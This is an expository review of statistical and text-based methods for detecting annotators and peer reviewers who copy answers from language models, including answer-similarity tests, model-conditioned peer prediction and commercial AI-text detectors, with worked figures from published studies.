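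If screening cut the 500 workers in the earlier example to 25 suspects, comparing those 25 with each other would take 300 tests. The threshold would rise to 0.00017, which is enough to flag the pair with 34 matches. But a person-fit screen may clear workers who copied an excellent model, since few of their answers are out of order. The divergence screen works better for these workers if the requester has trustworthy earlier results, for example from a supervised session, because a sudden rise in apparent ability could reveal chatbot use. Workers also don't have assigned seats, so a requester can't limit the search to neighbours as Uçar and Doğan did.

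A program can find groups by linking every pair whose match is improbable enough and treating linked people as one cluster. If A matches B and B matches C, all three join the same cluster, even if A and C have little in common. One false link can therefore bring in a whole group of honest people. Peng tried this on a licensing exam with 170 scored questions, using data from three test centres where the testing company had flagged 11 candidates for fraud. The cluster contained 10 of the 11 but also 37% of the other candidates.

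Spectral clustering, which divides a network of similarities where the connections are weakest, flagged 55% of the fraud suspects and 3% of the others. The sensitivity estimates are rough because there were only 11 suspects, and the company had identified them partly through statistical analysis. Peng recommends checking the linked groups by hand.

### Evidence on answers from language models

No published study appears to have measured the error rates of ω or the generalized binomial test on answers that people took from a language model. The exam results above show how these tests perform when one person copies another, and they may not apply to answers copied from a model. Strugatski and Alexandron describe detecting AI cheating on multiple-choice tests as almost unexplored.

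*Fighting Fire with Fire* is the closest test with a model as the suspected source. The researchers made barely visible changes to the images in multiple-choice questions so that chatbots would choose a particular wrong answer. Answers copied from a chatbot would then share its mistakes, which would otherwise be rare with a strong model. The changes worked on only 2% to 8% of the questions the chatbots had previously answered correctly, depending on the question set, but the researchers could combine those questions into one 20-question assignment.

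They asked each model every selected question 30 times to estimate p, the chance that it gives the planted answer. Five researchers estimated q, the chance that an honest student would choose it. Each question then adds to a score:

- ln(p/q) if the student gave the planted answer
- ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if they did not

If a model gives the planted answer all 30 times, a cautious estimate of p is 0.905. With q = 0.05, a match adds 2.9 to the score and a mismatch subtracts 2.3. Unlike a plain count of matches, this score gives more weight to the questions that best separate the model from honest students.

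For the three models used to design the assignment, the calculated sensitivity was at least 95%, and the test would flag fewer than 8 honest students in 10,000. These rates depend on the estimates of q, and the false positive rate rose to 2% when the researchers used a cautious 0.5 for every question instead. The calculations also assume that students who copy do so throughout and that a student's answers to different questions are independent.

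The choice of model mattered even more. The assignment still worked for Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers had not used in designing it, but keeping sensitivity at 95% for GPT-5.4 would have meant flagging 26% of honest students.

### What breaks the inference

A model can answer differently from one run or version to the next, and a worker may use a model or version the requester never tried. In the 40-task example, a worker whose answers match the reference model's 90% of the time has a 90% chance of being flagged. If the worker uses a different model or version whose answers match the reference model's only 75% of the time, the chance falls to 10%. Requesters should query each likely model many times per task, as *Fighting Fire with Fire* did, and keep the versions that were available while the workers were doing the tasks.

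Easy tasks make honest workers match the model too. If the match probability is 0.95, even perfect agreement on 40 tasks has a p-value of 0.13. Detailed guidelines also raise honest agreement, because they are meant to make people answer alike. Suppose training raises honest agreement with the model from 55% to 65%, but the requester still uses the old figure. The chance that an honest worker reaches 34 matches is then 0.0044 instead of 0.00006, and the check would flag about two of 500 honest workers.

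If many workers already use AI, a requester who takes the average match rate as the honest rate will miss more of them. For example, if a quarter of workers match the model 90% of the time and the rest match it 55% of the time, the average is 64%. Using 64% instead of 55% as the honest rate raises the threshold for flagging a worker from 34 matches to 37, and the chance of catching someone who matches the model 90% of the time falls from 90% to 42%. Estimating the honest rate from supervised workers avoids this problem, as it does for the timing and person-fit checks.

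The calculations also assume that one match does not make another more likely. An honest annotator who dislikes long replies will match a model with the same preference on many comparisons, so extreme match counts will be more common than the formula predicts. Romero and colleagues could check their formula against 100,000 honest pairs, but a requester who compares workers with a model gets only one result per supervised worker for each model. The requester would need tens of thousands of these results to confirm a false positive rate of 0.0001.

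### How many tasks workers need in common

Even perfect agreement can be too little evidence on a short set of tasks. With a match probability of 0.55 and the thresholds for 500 workers, it takes 16 tasks to flag someone who matches one model every time, and 25 to flag two workers who always match each other. Real copying is less consistent, so a sensible minimum is 40 tasks for comparison with one model and about 120 shared tasks for comparison between workers. If each copier matches the model on 90% of tasks, these minimums give roughly 90% sensitivity in each case. Tasks on which honest people and models usually agree should not count towards either total. Zeinfeld and colleagues' method for finding questions that separate people from chatbots can help choose better tasks.

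A model can answer every task, so a requester can compare workers with it even if they have no tasks in common. But the requester still has to know how often honest people would match the model on each task, and three to five labels per task are too few to estimate that. Giving everyone the same 40 tasks, and having supervised workers complete them too, solves this problem but requires extra labels. For the 6,400 annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference, it would add 256,000 labels, more than the project needed to label its 40,000 comparisons three to five times each. If 500 contractors did the same work at three labels per comparison, each would label 240 comparisons, and the 40 shared tasks would add only a sixth to their workload.

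## Scoring workers by what they add beyond a model's answers

To use ω or the generalized binomial test, a requester must know how often honest people would match a model. Peer prediction scores workers by how informative their answers are about other workers' answers, so it needs neither that rate nor an answer key. Zhang, Pang and colleagues adapted it to detect people who copy a language model. Their score counts only what workers' answers have in common beyond the model's own answers.

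### Agreement scores and the Dawid–Skene model

The simplest peer-prediction score is output agreement, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes as the average number of questions on which one worker agrees with another. Workers who copy the same chatbot score very well on it, and so does anyone who always gives the most common answer. For example, if honest workers each call 5% of messages toxic, and any two of them both call the same message toxic only 2% of the time, they agree on 94% of messages. A worker who answers "not toxic" every time without reading agrees with each of them on 95%.

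The Dawid–Skene model, which two statisticians published in 1979, gives reliable workers more weight. It assumes that each item has one true answer, and it estimates the true answers and the workers' reliability together. Each worker has a confusion matrix, a table of the chance Γ(k, l) that they give answer l when the true answer is k. If workers answer independently,

P(true answer is k) ∝ π_k × Γ₁(k, l₁) × Γ₂(k, l₂) × …

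Here π_k is the share of items whose true answer is k, l₁ is the first worker's answer, and ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. A program fits the model in four steps:

1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Count how often each worker gave each answer when the estimated truth was k, which gives their confusion matrix.
3. Use the formula to estimate the true answers again.
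4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

A worker's score is then their estimated chance of giving the true answer, averaged over the possible answers and weighted by how common each one is.

The assumption that workers answer independently lets copiers go undetected. Suppose both answers to a yes-or-no item are equally likely beforehand, and three workers are each right 80% of the time. If two say "yes" and one says "no", the odds of "yes" are 4 × 4 × ¼ = 4, a probability of 80%. But if the two who said "yes" copied the same chatbot, their answers are only one piece of evidence, and the correct odds are 4 × ¼ = 1, a probability of 50%.

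The error also affects the workers' scores. If three of five workers always copy the same chatbot, they win every majority vote, so step 2 gives them perfect accuracy. Honest workers who agree with the chatbot 70% of the time get an accuracy of 70%. Repeating the steps changes nothing, because the model already treats the chatbot's answers as correct.

Song, Liu and Zhang, in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, note that most methods of this type assume independent workers and are vulnerable to collusion. According to *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), two well-known extensions, MACE and GLAD, also assume independence, and language models with similar training data violate this assumption. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs an example with three models as annotators, two of which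 tend to make the same mistakes. In this example, a method that assumes independence picks the wrong label even when it starts with each model's correct error rates.

Trusted labels can keep the estimates from settling on a chatbot's answers. *VGGSounder* (2025), which labelled what people can see and hear in video clips, fixed the true answers for a trusted subset of items and used them to estimate each annotator's initial confusion matrix. A requester could do the same with labels from supervised workers. This would show how often copiers' answers differ from those of honest people, but the statistical model would still treat the copiers' matching answers on other items as independent evidence.

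Dawid–Skene also works poorly for questions of opinion. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) explains that the method assumes a single true answer and treats every departure from it as noise. If 60% of people prefer one reply and 40% the other, the method treats the 40% as mistaken.

### Removing the model's share of the agreement

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) introduced a score called correlated agreement that doesn't reward workers for always giving the most common answer. It rewards two workers for agreeing on the same item and subtracts how often one worker's answer to an item agrees with the other's answer to a different item. Someone who always answers "not toxic" agrees equally often in both cases and scores zero. Workers who copy the same chatbot still score well because the chatbot's answers vary from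 item to item, so the workers agree more often on the same item than on different ones.

Zhang and colleagues remove this advantage by comparing only items to which a model gives the same answer. Their method, conditioned correlated agreement, works as follows:

1. Have a model answer the items, or a random share of them. These are the reference model answers.
2. Group the items by the reference answer.
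3. Within each group, decide which pairs of answers count as agreeing. For yes-or-no questions, these are normally identical answers. On a longer scale, they are pairs that occur together on the same item more often than chance predicts, so "A is slightly better" and "A is clearly better" may count.
4. For each item a worker answered, pick a random peer who also answered it, and add 1 if the two agree.
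5. Pick another item from the same group that the peer answered. Subtract 1 if the worker's answer to the original item agrees with the peer's answer to this one.
6. Average the results within each group, then combine the groups according to their share of all items.

Suppose two honest workers each say "yes" to 70% of the items that the model labels "yes", and both say "yes" to 55%. They both say "no" to 15%, so they agree on 70% of the items. If their answers were compared on two different items from this group, they would agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Their score is the difference, 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12. Two copiers who say "yes" to every item in the group agree 100% of the time whether the items are the same or different, so they score 0.

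For yes-or-no answers, the expected score of two honest workers is

½ × Σ_z P(z) Σ_x,x′ |P(x, x′ | z) − P(x | z) P(x′ | z)|

where z is the reference answer, and x and x′ are the two workers' answers. The expression inside the bars is the difference between how often a pair of answers occurs and how often it would occur by chance. In the example, that difference is 0.06 for each of the four possible pairs, and half their sum is 0.12. Zhang and colleagues print the formula without the ½, which doubles every score but leaves the ranking of workers unchanged.

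Now suppose the model labels half of all items "yes" and half "no", and honest workers also agree with the model on 70% of the "no" items.

| Pair of workers | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest workers | 70% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| One honest worker and one copier | 70% | 0.20 | 0 |

Only the conditioned score ranks the honest workers higher. It measures whether workers differ from the model on the same items as each other, so it doesn't penalise the honest workers for agreeing with the model on 70% of items.

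An honest worker scores zero when paired with a copier, so honest workers' average score falls as more workers copy. In this example, it drops from 0.12 to 0.096 if 20% of workers copy, and to 0.06 if half do. A requester therefore can't reuse one project's threshold for another.

### What the method assumes

The method assumes that items are independent draws of the same kind and that workers are broadly alike. It also requires an assumption about how copied answers relate to the reference answers, and Zhang and colleagues offer a strict version and a looser one.

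Under the strict version, once the reference answer is known, a copier's answer must reveal almost nothing more about the true answer or another copier's answer. Then no form of cheating can outscore honest work by more than a small margin. The looser version requires only that, beyond the reference answers, two honest workers' answers have more in common than two copiers' answers do, or than a copier's and an honest worker's do. This is enough to make honest work score higher than copying, clicking at random, or doing either on randomly chosen items.

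The strict version failed in the researchers' own data. Copied answers had more in common with other answers than random clicking would produce, even when the copied and reference answers came from separate runs of the same model.

A likely reason is that a model's answers vary between runs on some items and not on others. Suppose a chatbot always gives the same answer on 80% of items, half of them "yes" and half "no", and answers the rest at random, with equal odds. Among the items with a "yes" reference answer, two copiers who query the chatbot separately will agree 90% of the time, against 82% by chance. They score 0.08, two-thirds of what the honest workers scored. If the requester ran the model ten times on each item and grouped items by the number of "yes" answers, nearly all of this agreement beyond chance would disappear, but each group would contain fewer items.

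Items that are hard for models may also be hard for people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that crowdworkers were more divided about texts on which models disagreed with each other. Workers who copy a model's answers may therefore still show some agreement with honest workers after the scoring accounts for those answers.

The looser version held in almost every test. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of copiers with pairs of honest workers in 100 combinations of dataset and models, always taking the reference answers from one of the copied models. Honest pairs had more in common than copiers in 99 of them. The exception was GPT-4 on preference labels, where copiers scored 0.256 on the researchers' scale and honest workers scored 0.225. This exception matters more than one case in 100 normally would, because GPT-4 was the strongest of the five models.

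### Experiments with simulated copiers

The researchers used two sets of human labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 3,459 comments on political news were hateful, offensive or toxic. Five workers judged each comment, and the average worker judged 73. In the other, people recruited through Prolific compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot replies on a five-point scale. Two ordinary labellers and two experts judged each pair, and each person judged about 180 pairs.

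Neither dataset records who used AI, so Zhang and colleagues treated all the original labels as honest and replaced some workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of workers copied a model, up to 20% clicked at random, and up to 20% gave the dataset's most common answer nine times out of ten. The copied model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, or a small open model (Gemma 2 2B, Phi-3.5 mini or Mistral 7B). Separate runs of the same model supplied the reference answers.

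The table shows the average AUC for preference labels. "Non-model agreement" is a simpler score that counts agreement between workers only when their shared answer differs from the reference answer.

| Copied model | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Non-model agreement | Dawid–Skene | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
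| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The large advantage over the other methods appears only with GPT-4. For the other four models, Dawid–Skene did as well or better, probably because those weaker models' preferences differed enough from people's that it treated the copiers as unreliable. A model whose choices resemble the majority's is harder to recognise as an outlier, and workers are now more likely to copy such a model.

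The conditioned score was also steadier. When GPT-4 was the copied model, the score's AUC was 0.77 or lower in one trial in ten, depending on the mix of cheaters. For the other methods, that figure was between 0.40 and 0.45, so they sometimes ranked honest workers as more suspicious than cheaters.

On the comments, the conditioned score's AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. The score beat the best alternative by only 0.01 or 0.02 when the copied model was GPT-4. Across both datasets, it came first or tied for first in 15 of 20 combinations of model and question.

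The method succeeded with GPT-4 as the target, even though copiers of GPT-4 had more in common with each other than honest workers did, because copiers made up at most 20% of the simulated workforce and most of their peers were therefore honest. If a copier and an honest worker scored 0.10 as a pair on the researchers' scale, copiers would outscore honest workers only when they reached about 44% of the workforce.

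These AUCs measure how well the method detects cheating in general, not just AI use, because the cheaters include people who clicked at random or repeated the common answer. An AUC of 0.85 is too low to support accusations, because a threshold strict enough to spare nearly all honest workers would probably miss most cheaters. The researchers acknowledge that some of the supposedly honest workers may also have cheated, in which case the true AUC could be higher.

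### How many items the score needs

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of items with reference answers from 20% to 100%, with 15% of workers copying a model. The AUC rose with the share. With reference answers for half the items, their method beat ordinary correlated agreement in every case except GPT-3.5 Turbo on hatefulness. When people's and models' answers differed clearly, 20% was sometimes enough.

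A model can label thousands of items cheaply, so using a small sample saves little money, and it makes individual scores much noisier. In the yes-or-no example, honest workers average 0.12 and copiers 0. If the requester draws one peer and one comparison item for each answer, a worker's score has a standard error of about 0.05 after 180 items, but 0.11 after a 20% sample of 36. With the 20 to 30 comparisons per annotator in HelpSteer3-Preference, the standard error would be about 0.13, larger than the 0.12 gap between honest workers and copiers. Drawing more peers reduces the noise somewhat, but few datasets have more than four other labels for each item.

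Workers don't all need to complete the same set of tasks, which is this method's advantage over the answer-similarity tests. A worker can share each item with a different peer, as long as each peer has answered other items in the same group.

### Guessing the model

In the main experiments, the requester always knew which model the cheaters had copied. When the reference answers came from a different model, copied answers often kept much more in common with honest workers' answers.

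Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each worker once for every model they might have used and keeping the lowest score. An honest worker should do reasonably well whichever model the requester uses, while a copier should do badly with at least one. This worked better than the alternatives when cheaters chose at random between two models and the requester had both. With more models, some honest workers will get a low score by chance because the scores are noisy, so a requester should set the threshold using supervised workers scored the same way.

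The researchers worry less about cheaters who each use a different model, because they expect Dawid–Skene to identify them as outliers. Their own preference data cast some doubt on this. After removing what GPT-3.5 Turbo's reference answers explained, a worker copying that model and one copying GPT-4 still scored 0.197 together, about three-quarters of the 0.267 for two honest workers. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even across companies, which also suggests that workers copying different leading models would not look like outliers.

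### Mixed answers and unusual opinions

A worker who copies a random half of their answers from a model can expect about half the honest score, or 0.06 in the example, which is hard to tell from bad luck or a careless week. A worker who copies only on the hardest comparisons may lose even less. Those comparisons add little to anyone's score because honest workers barely agree on them beyond chance.

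Workers could also judge each item themselves and combine their answer with the model's, for example by answering "yes" if either answer is "yes". Zhang and colleagues prove that this can score higher than honest work when copied answers have something in common beyond the reference answers. In one version of their constructed case, honest workers score 0.28 and workers who blend answers score 0.32. Lazy workers are unlikely to do this, because it takes more effort than honest work. But a conscientious worker who consults a chatbot before deciding may do something similar, and the researchers conclude that detecting it may take many checks against trusted answers.

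Honest people can also score low because they hold minority views. Suppose 10% of annotators judge politeness by standards unrelated to those of the other 90%, but each group is equally consistent. If pairs from the same group score 0.12 and mixed pairs score 0, the average is 0.108 for the majority and 0.012 for the minority. A requester who removed the lowest scorers would remove the minority along with the copiers. Pairing people with peers of a similar background would help only if several such peers had judged each item.

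### Stronger models

Zhang and colleagues warn that their method can reward shared mistakes if models become much better than people. If the reference answers are always right, any agreement between workers beyond those answers must come from making the same mistakes. Honest workers who make independent mistakes would then score zero, like copiers, and workers who are misled by the same trick question would score highest.

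All five models in the experiments are now old, and newer ones may leave less for honest workers to add. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, models agreed with the human annotators about as much as those annotators agreed with each other, while crowdworkers agreed with those annotators less. He, Leng and colleagues (2025) found in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* that whether a model can be told apart from a human annotator depends on the task. A language model was statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator on a set of film ratings, but they could not establish this for PolitiFact, a dataset from a fact-checking site. Before relying on the method, a requester can check the looser assumption by having supervised workers label some items and comparing their labels with those from repeated runs of current models. No published study appears to have tested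 the method on workers known to have used a chatbot.

### Extensions to written answers and repeated work

Zhang and colleagues also tried the idea on peer reviews. GPT-4 turned each review into 19 numbers recording whether it was positive (1), negative (−1) or silent (0) about aspects such as clarity and novelty. They then removed from each review whatever pointed in the same direction as a model-written review of the same paper, and compared the remainders:

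v′ = v − (v · u) u

Here v is the review's list of numbers, u is the model-written review's list scaled to length 1, and v · u is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. If the model's review praises clarity and novelty, and a human review praises both but criticises the experiments, only the criticism remains, and nothing remains of a review copied from the model's.

Researchers simulated 188 reviewers using human reviews of 500 ICLR papers. They detected cheaters better by comparing what the reviews added beyond a model's answers than by comparing whole reviews, but they saw much room for improvement because human reviews vary so much.

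Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, use a language model to measure how well one review predicts another reviewer's, without reducing the reviews to a list of numbers. A version that accounts for a synopsis of the item penalised AI-written reviews more effectively, presumably because a reviewer earns little for repeating what the synopsis says.

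*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) uses repeated answers from the same worker in place of answers from peers. It compares a worker's repeated answers on one task with their answers on others to measure how much the answers depend on the task. The repeats must be independent of each other, so the method can work for a program but not for a person who remembers the task. A chatbot that answers consistently would also score high, so the score can't reveal whether a worker copied from one.

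Requesters with access to trusted judgements may not need peer prediction. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied a simpler scheme. The requester checks a random share of the work against a trusted evaluator, pays for that share according to agreement, and pays for the rest unconditionally. They showed that this scheme gives stronger incentives for honest effort than a large set of peer-prediction methods and needs fewer trusted evaluations. Their example was teaching assistants who check students' grading of each other's work. If the task is to judge preferences, the requester would have to decide whose taste to trust, and workers could still pass the checks by submitting a chatbot's answers if those answers matched that taste.

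## Judging written answers and reviews by their text

When workers write something, the wording can help a requester estimate what share of a large collection of texts came from a language model, or judge whether a model wrote one particular text. Estimating the share is easier, because a method can misjudge many individual sentences and still get the total nearly right.

### Estimating the share of AI text in a collection

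After ChatGPT's release, some adjectives suddenly became common in reviews of machine-learning papers. Sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024 were 35 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous" and 10 times as likely to contain "commendable". Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, used such shifts to estimate how much of the text came from a model. They treated the reviews as a mixture:

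(1 − α)P + αQ

P describes the sentences people write, Q describes the sentences a model writes, and α (alpha) is the model's share. The method has four steps:

1. Collect reviews from before ChatGPT, and have a chatbot review papers using the instructions that human reviewers received.
2. For each adjective t, find the share of human sentences that contain it, p(t), and the share of AI sentences that contain it, q(t).
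3. Calculate P(x), the probability of each new sentence x if a person wrote it. This is the product of p(t) for every adjective in the sentence and 1 − p(t) for every adjective not in it. Calculate Q(x) in the same way from q(t).
4. Find the α that makes the whole collection most probable, by maximising L(α) = Σ ln((1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)) over all sentences.

Suppose the method used only one adjective, which appears in 0.1% of human sentences, 3.5% of AI sentences and 0.44% of the sentences in a new collection. The best-fitting α is (0.44 − 0.1) / (3.5 − 0.1), or 10%. This is the same correction that turns a flagged rate into a contamination rate. The standard error is 0.6 percentage points with 100,000 sentences, but about 9 points with 500. The adjective is little help in judging a single sentence, because 96.5% of AI sentences don't contain it.

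Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and AI reviews with known AI shares of up to 25%. The estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share, even for conferences whose reviews they had not used to build the method. They then estimated that AI had written or substantially changed 10.6% of sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024, 9.1% for NeurIPS 2023, 6.5% for CoRL 2023 and 16.9% for EMNLP 2023. For the first three conferences, the estimates for reviews written before ChatGPT's release were between 1.6% and 2.4%, which gives an idea of the method's error. Reviews for Nature's journals showed no significant increase.

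The AI share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and in those whose writers reported low confidence, but this doesn't establish that the reviewers had delegated their judgement. The estimate barely rose when the researchers had ChatGPT correct only typing errors and grammar in human reviews. When ChatGPT expanded a human reviewer's outline into full paragraphs, however, the method counted nearly all of the result as AI text. Most of the AI text counted in the 2024 figures could therefore be reviewers' own notes that ChatGPT had written up.

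### The 21% estimate for ICLR 2026

Later estimates are higher. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a classifier on reviews from 2021 and on reviews by one model, DeepSeek Reasoner. It flagged only 2 of 3,824 ICLR reviews from 2022 and 2023, which suggests very few false positives, but it flagged 7% of those from 2024 and 20% of those from 2025. It also flagged 12% of the 2025 reviews for the journal *Nature Communications*. The classifier may have missed an unknown number of reviews by other models, so the figures for 2024 and 2025 may be too low.

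The most widely reported figure comes from Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran the company's EditLens model on the reviews for ICLR 2026. EditLens puts each text in one of five categories: fully human-written, lightly AI-edited, moderately AI-edited, heavily AI-edited, or fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. These classifications are predictions from the wording, as Emi had no record of how the reviewers worked.

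False positives on unaided writing probably explain almost none of the 21%. EditLens put none of the about 13,000 ICLR 2022 reviews in the top category, so its false positive rate on such reviews is probably below 0.023%. That rate would account for fewer than 20 of the 15,899, unless reviewers' own writing has changed since then.

It is less clear whether those reviewers let AI judge the paper. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), fully AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.4, against 4.1 for human ones. Emi argues that these reviewers did let AI judge the paper, because reviewers who used AI only to polish their wording would have no reason to give a different score. But the gap is small, and it could also arise because reviewers who rely on AI are more lenient or know less about the subject.

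Another detector, which examines a review's claims as well as its style, gives a much lower figure. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) splits a review into separate claims and measures how closely each one matches claims in three AI-written reviews of the same paper. Different models tend to make the same points, while people make more unusual ones, even if a model later polishes their prose. The researchers ran both detectors on reviews of about 600 papers from ICLR 2026.

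| Predicted category | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Human review polished or edited by AI | 32% | 61% |
| Human-written | 44% | 34% |

Sem-Detect caught only 65% of AI reviews in a test with unfamiliar models and prompts. At that rate, the 5% it flagged would imply a true share of 8% if it never mislabelled other reviews, or 3% if it mislabelled 3% of them. The results from the two detectors suggest that AI wrote the text of about a fifth of the reviews, but that fewer reviewers took their whole assessment from it. This interpretation depends on Sem-Detect, which its developers trained on simulated polishing, in which the model was told to keep every original judgement. Real reviewers may also ask a chatbot to add a few weaknesses.

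The newest figure, 49%, is higher again. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026) collected 1,559 recent reviews from 47 journals that publish their reviews. Pangram's detector labelled 770 of them AI-generated. The sample does not represent all journals, but it covers fields outside machine learning.

### How detectors judge a single text

Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the perplexity of a text is

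exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p_i)

Here n is the number of words and p_i is the probability of word i. Three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of 2.5. Chatbots tend to produce likely words, so low perplexity is a reason to suspect AI use, but formulaic human writing can also have low perplexity. Fast-DetectGPT improves on this by comparing the text's probability with that of alternative wordings.

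Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero instead learn from large collections of human and AI text. Duarte and colleagues compared the two approaches on reviews written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. With thresholds set to flag 0.1% of human reviews, Fast-DetectGPT caught 2% of the AI reviews, EditLens 61% and Sem-Detect 76%. These figures are rough because the test included only about 600 human reviews, too few to measure a rate of one in a thousand.

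A requester can also ask a current chatbot who wrote a text. This used to work badly. GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 41% of pre-ChatGPT survey answers in Zhang, Katoh and Pei's test, and it judged the wording correctly only 55% of the time in Desai and colleagues' tests. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time on the same documents as Desai and colleagues used for GPT-4o. In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each detected 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers on that test works at Pangram, but other tests also find few false positives. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period before AI text was common.

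These results contrast sharply with those from 2023. According to Topaz and Bahl, Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues compared 14 detectors and found that overall accuracy was below 80% and that the detectors missed about half of the AI texts that had been edited or paraphrased. In another test that year, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers, but almost none by American schoolchildren.

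Much of the old advice about detectors rests on such findings, which no longer describe the best tools. Many of the conference reviews from before ChatGPT were by non-native speakers, and EditLens classified none of the ICLR 2022 reviews as fully AI-generated. This result is reassuring about scientists, but it is weaker evidence about annotators with less fluent English. Detection is also worse in languages other than English. Pangram 4 detected 71% of the AI texts in one non-English set.

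Even good detectors label some texts differently. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 articles that an older version of Pangram had labelled AI-written, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them human. The false positive rate also depends on which labels a requester counts as AI use. Both detectors have a "mixed" label, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram wrongly flagged far more pre-ChatGPT essays when that label counted as AI use. GPTZero's false positive rate rose only slightly when the researchers added "mixed" labels, but about tenfold when they also added its lower-confidence labels.

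### Polished and mixed texts

The low false positive rates apply to people who wrote without any help. Two papers measured how often Pangram flags texts that people and models produced together. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested abstracts of scientific papers that Gemini 3 Flash had rewritten. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) separated the source of a text's ideas from that of its words.

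| How the text was produced | Flagged by Pangram |
|---|---|
| People wrote abstracts in 2013–15 | 0% |
| People wrote stories from a model's outline | 8% |
| A model made minor corrections to students' essays | 55% |
| A model rewrote the 2013–15 abstracts to improve the prose | 64% |
| A model wrote documents from detailed human outlines | 92% |
| A model wrote new abstracts from the 2013–15 articles | 97% |
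| A second program disguised the model's abstracts | under 4% |

Suppose that of 1,000 workers, 100 submit a model's answers, 200 write their own and have a model correct the grammar, and 700 use no AI. If the detector flags 97% of the first group, 55% of the second and 0.1% of the third, it flags about 208 workers: 97 who submitted a model's answers, 110 who used a model only for grammar, and one who used no AI. If the rules allow grammar correction, more than half of the flagged workers followed the rules.

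This changes why people writing in a second language risk being flagged. A good detector may rarely mistake their unaided English for a chatbot's, but they have more reason to ask a chatbot for corrections, and those corrections trigger the flag. The effect also occurs in Arabic. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that a commercial detector wrongly flagged 88% of human-written Arabic articles after slight polishing by two open models.

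Reviewers may also rewrite their text to stay anonymous. In Desai and colleagues' study, Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55% of about 15,000 confidential ICML 2020 reviews from the review alone. After Gemini disguised the style of another set of private reviews, the share that Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini could each attribute fell from about 41% to about 15%. If a requester asks a chatbot whether AI wrote a review, the chatbot may also be able to identify the reviewer.

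Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but only 2% of recent chemistry abstracts, and they link higher scores to long words and academic vocabulary. But the detector flagged no theology abstracts from 2013–15, so greater use of AI in theology could explain much of the gap. A conference that finds a similar gap between its fields could run the detector on older reviews from each field before blaming the detector or the reviewers.

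Detectors can also misjudge documents with several authors. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) ran Pangram on a published article that openly reproduced passages by ChatGPT. Pangram rated the document 93% human and confidently classified some of the ChatGPT passages as human-written. In other trials, identical sentences changed category when the surrounding text changed. An AI label on one sentence of a longer review is therefore weak evidence that a model wrote that sentence.

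Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens to detect whether a document's ideas came from a person or a language model. A language model summarizes each document as an outline in different words, and a classifier judges the outline. IdeaLens flagged 7% of the documents that a model had written from detailed human outlines, while Pangram flagged 92%. Of the 50 stories that people had written from a model's outline, IdeaLens flagged 34 and Pangram flagged only four. The people who wrote those stories resemble annotators who ask a chatbot which reply is better and then explain its choice in their own words. However, IdeaLens was trained on documents of at least 500 words, at least ten times as long as a typical annotator's explanation.

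### Experienced readers and favourite words

People's ability to recognise AI text depends on how familiar they are with it. Liang and colleagues (2024) cited studies in which readers barely did better than chance. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that people who rarely use language models still do badly and are too sure of their answers. But five people who often used models for writing misjudged only 1 of 300 articles by majority vote. The researchers had picked these five for their skill, and a project can't usually afford five expert readers per text. The articles were also much longer than most of what annotators write.

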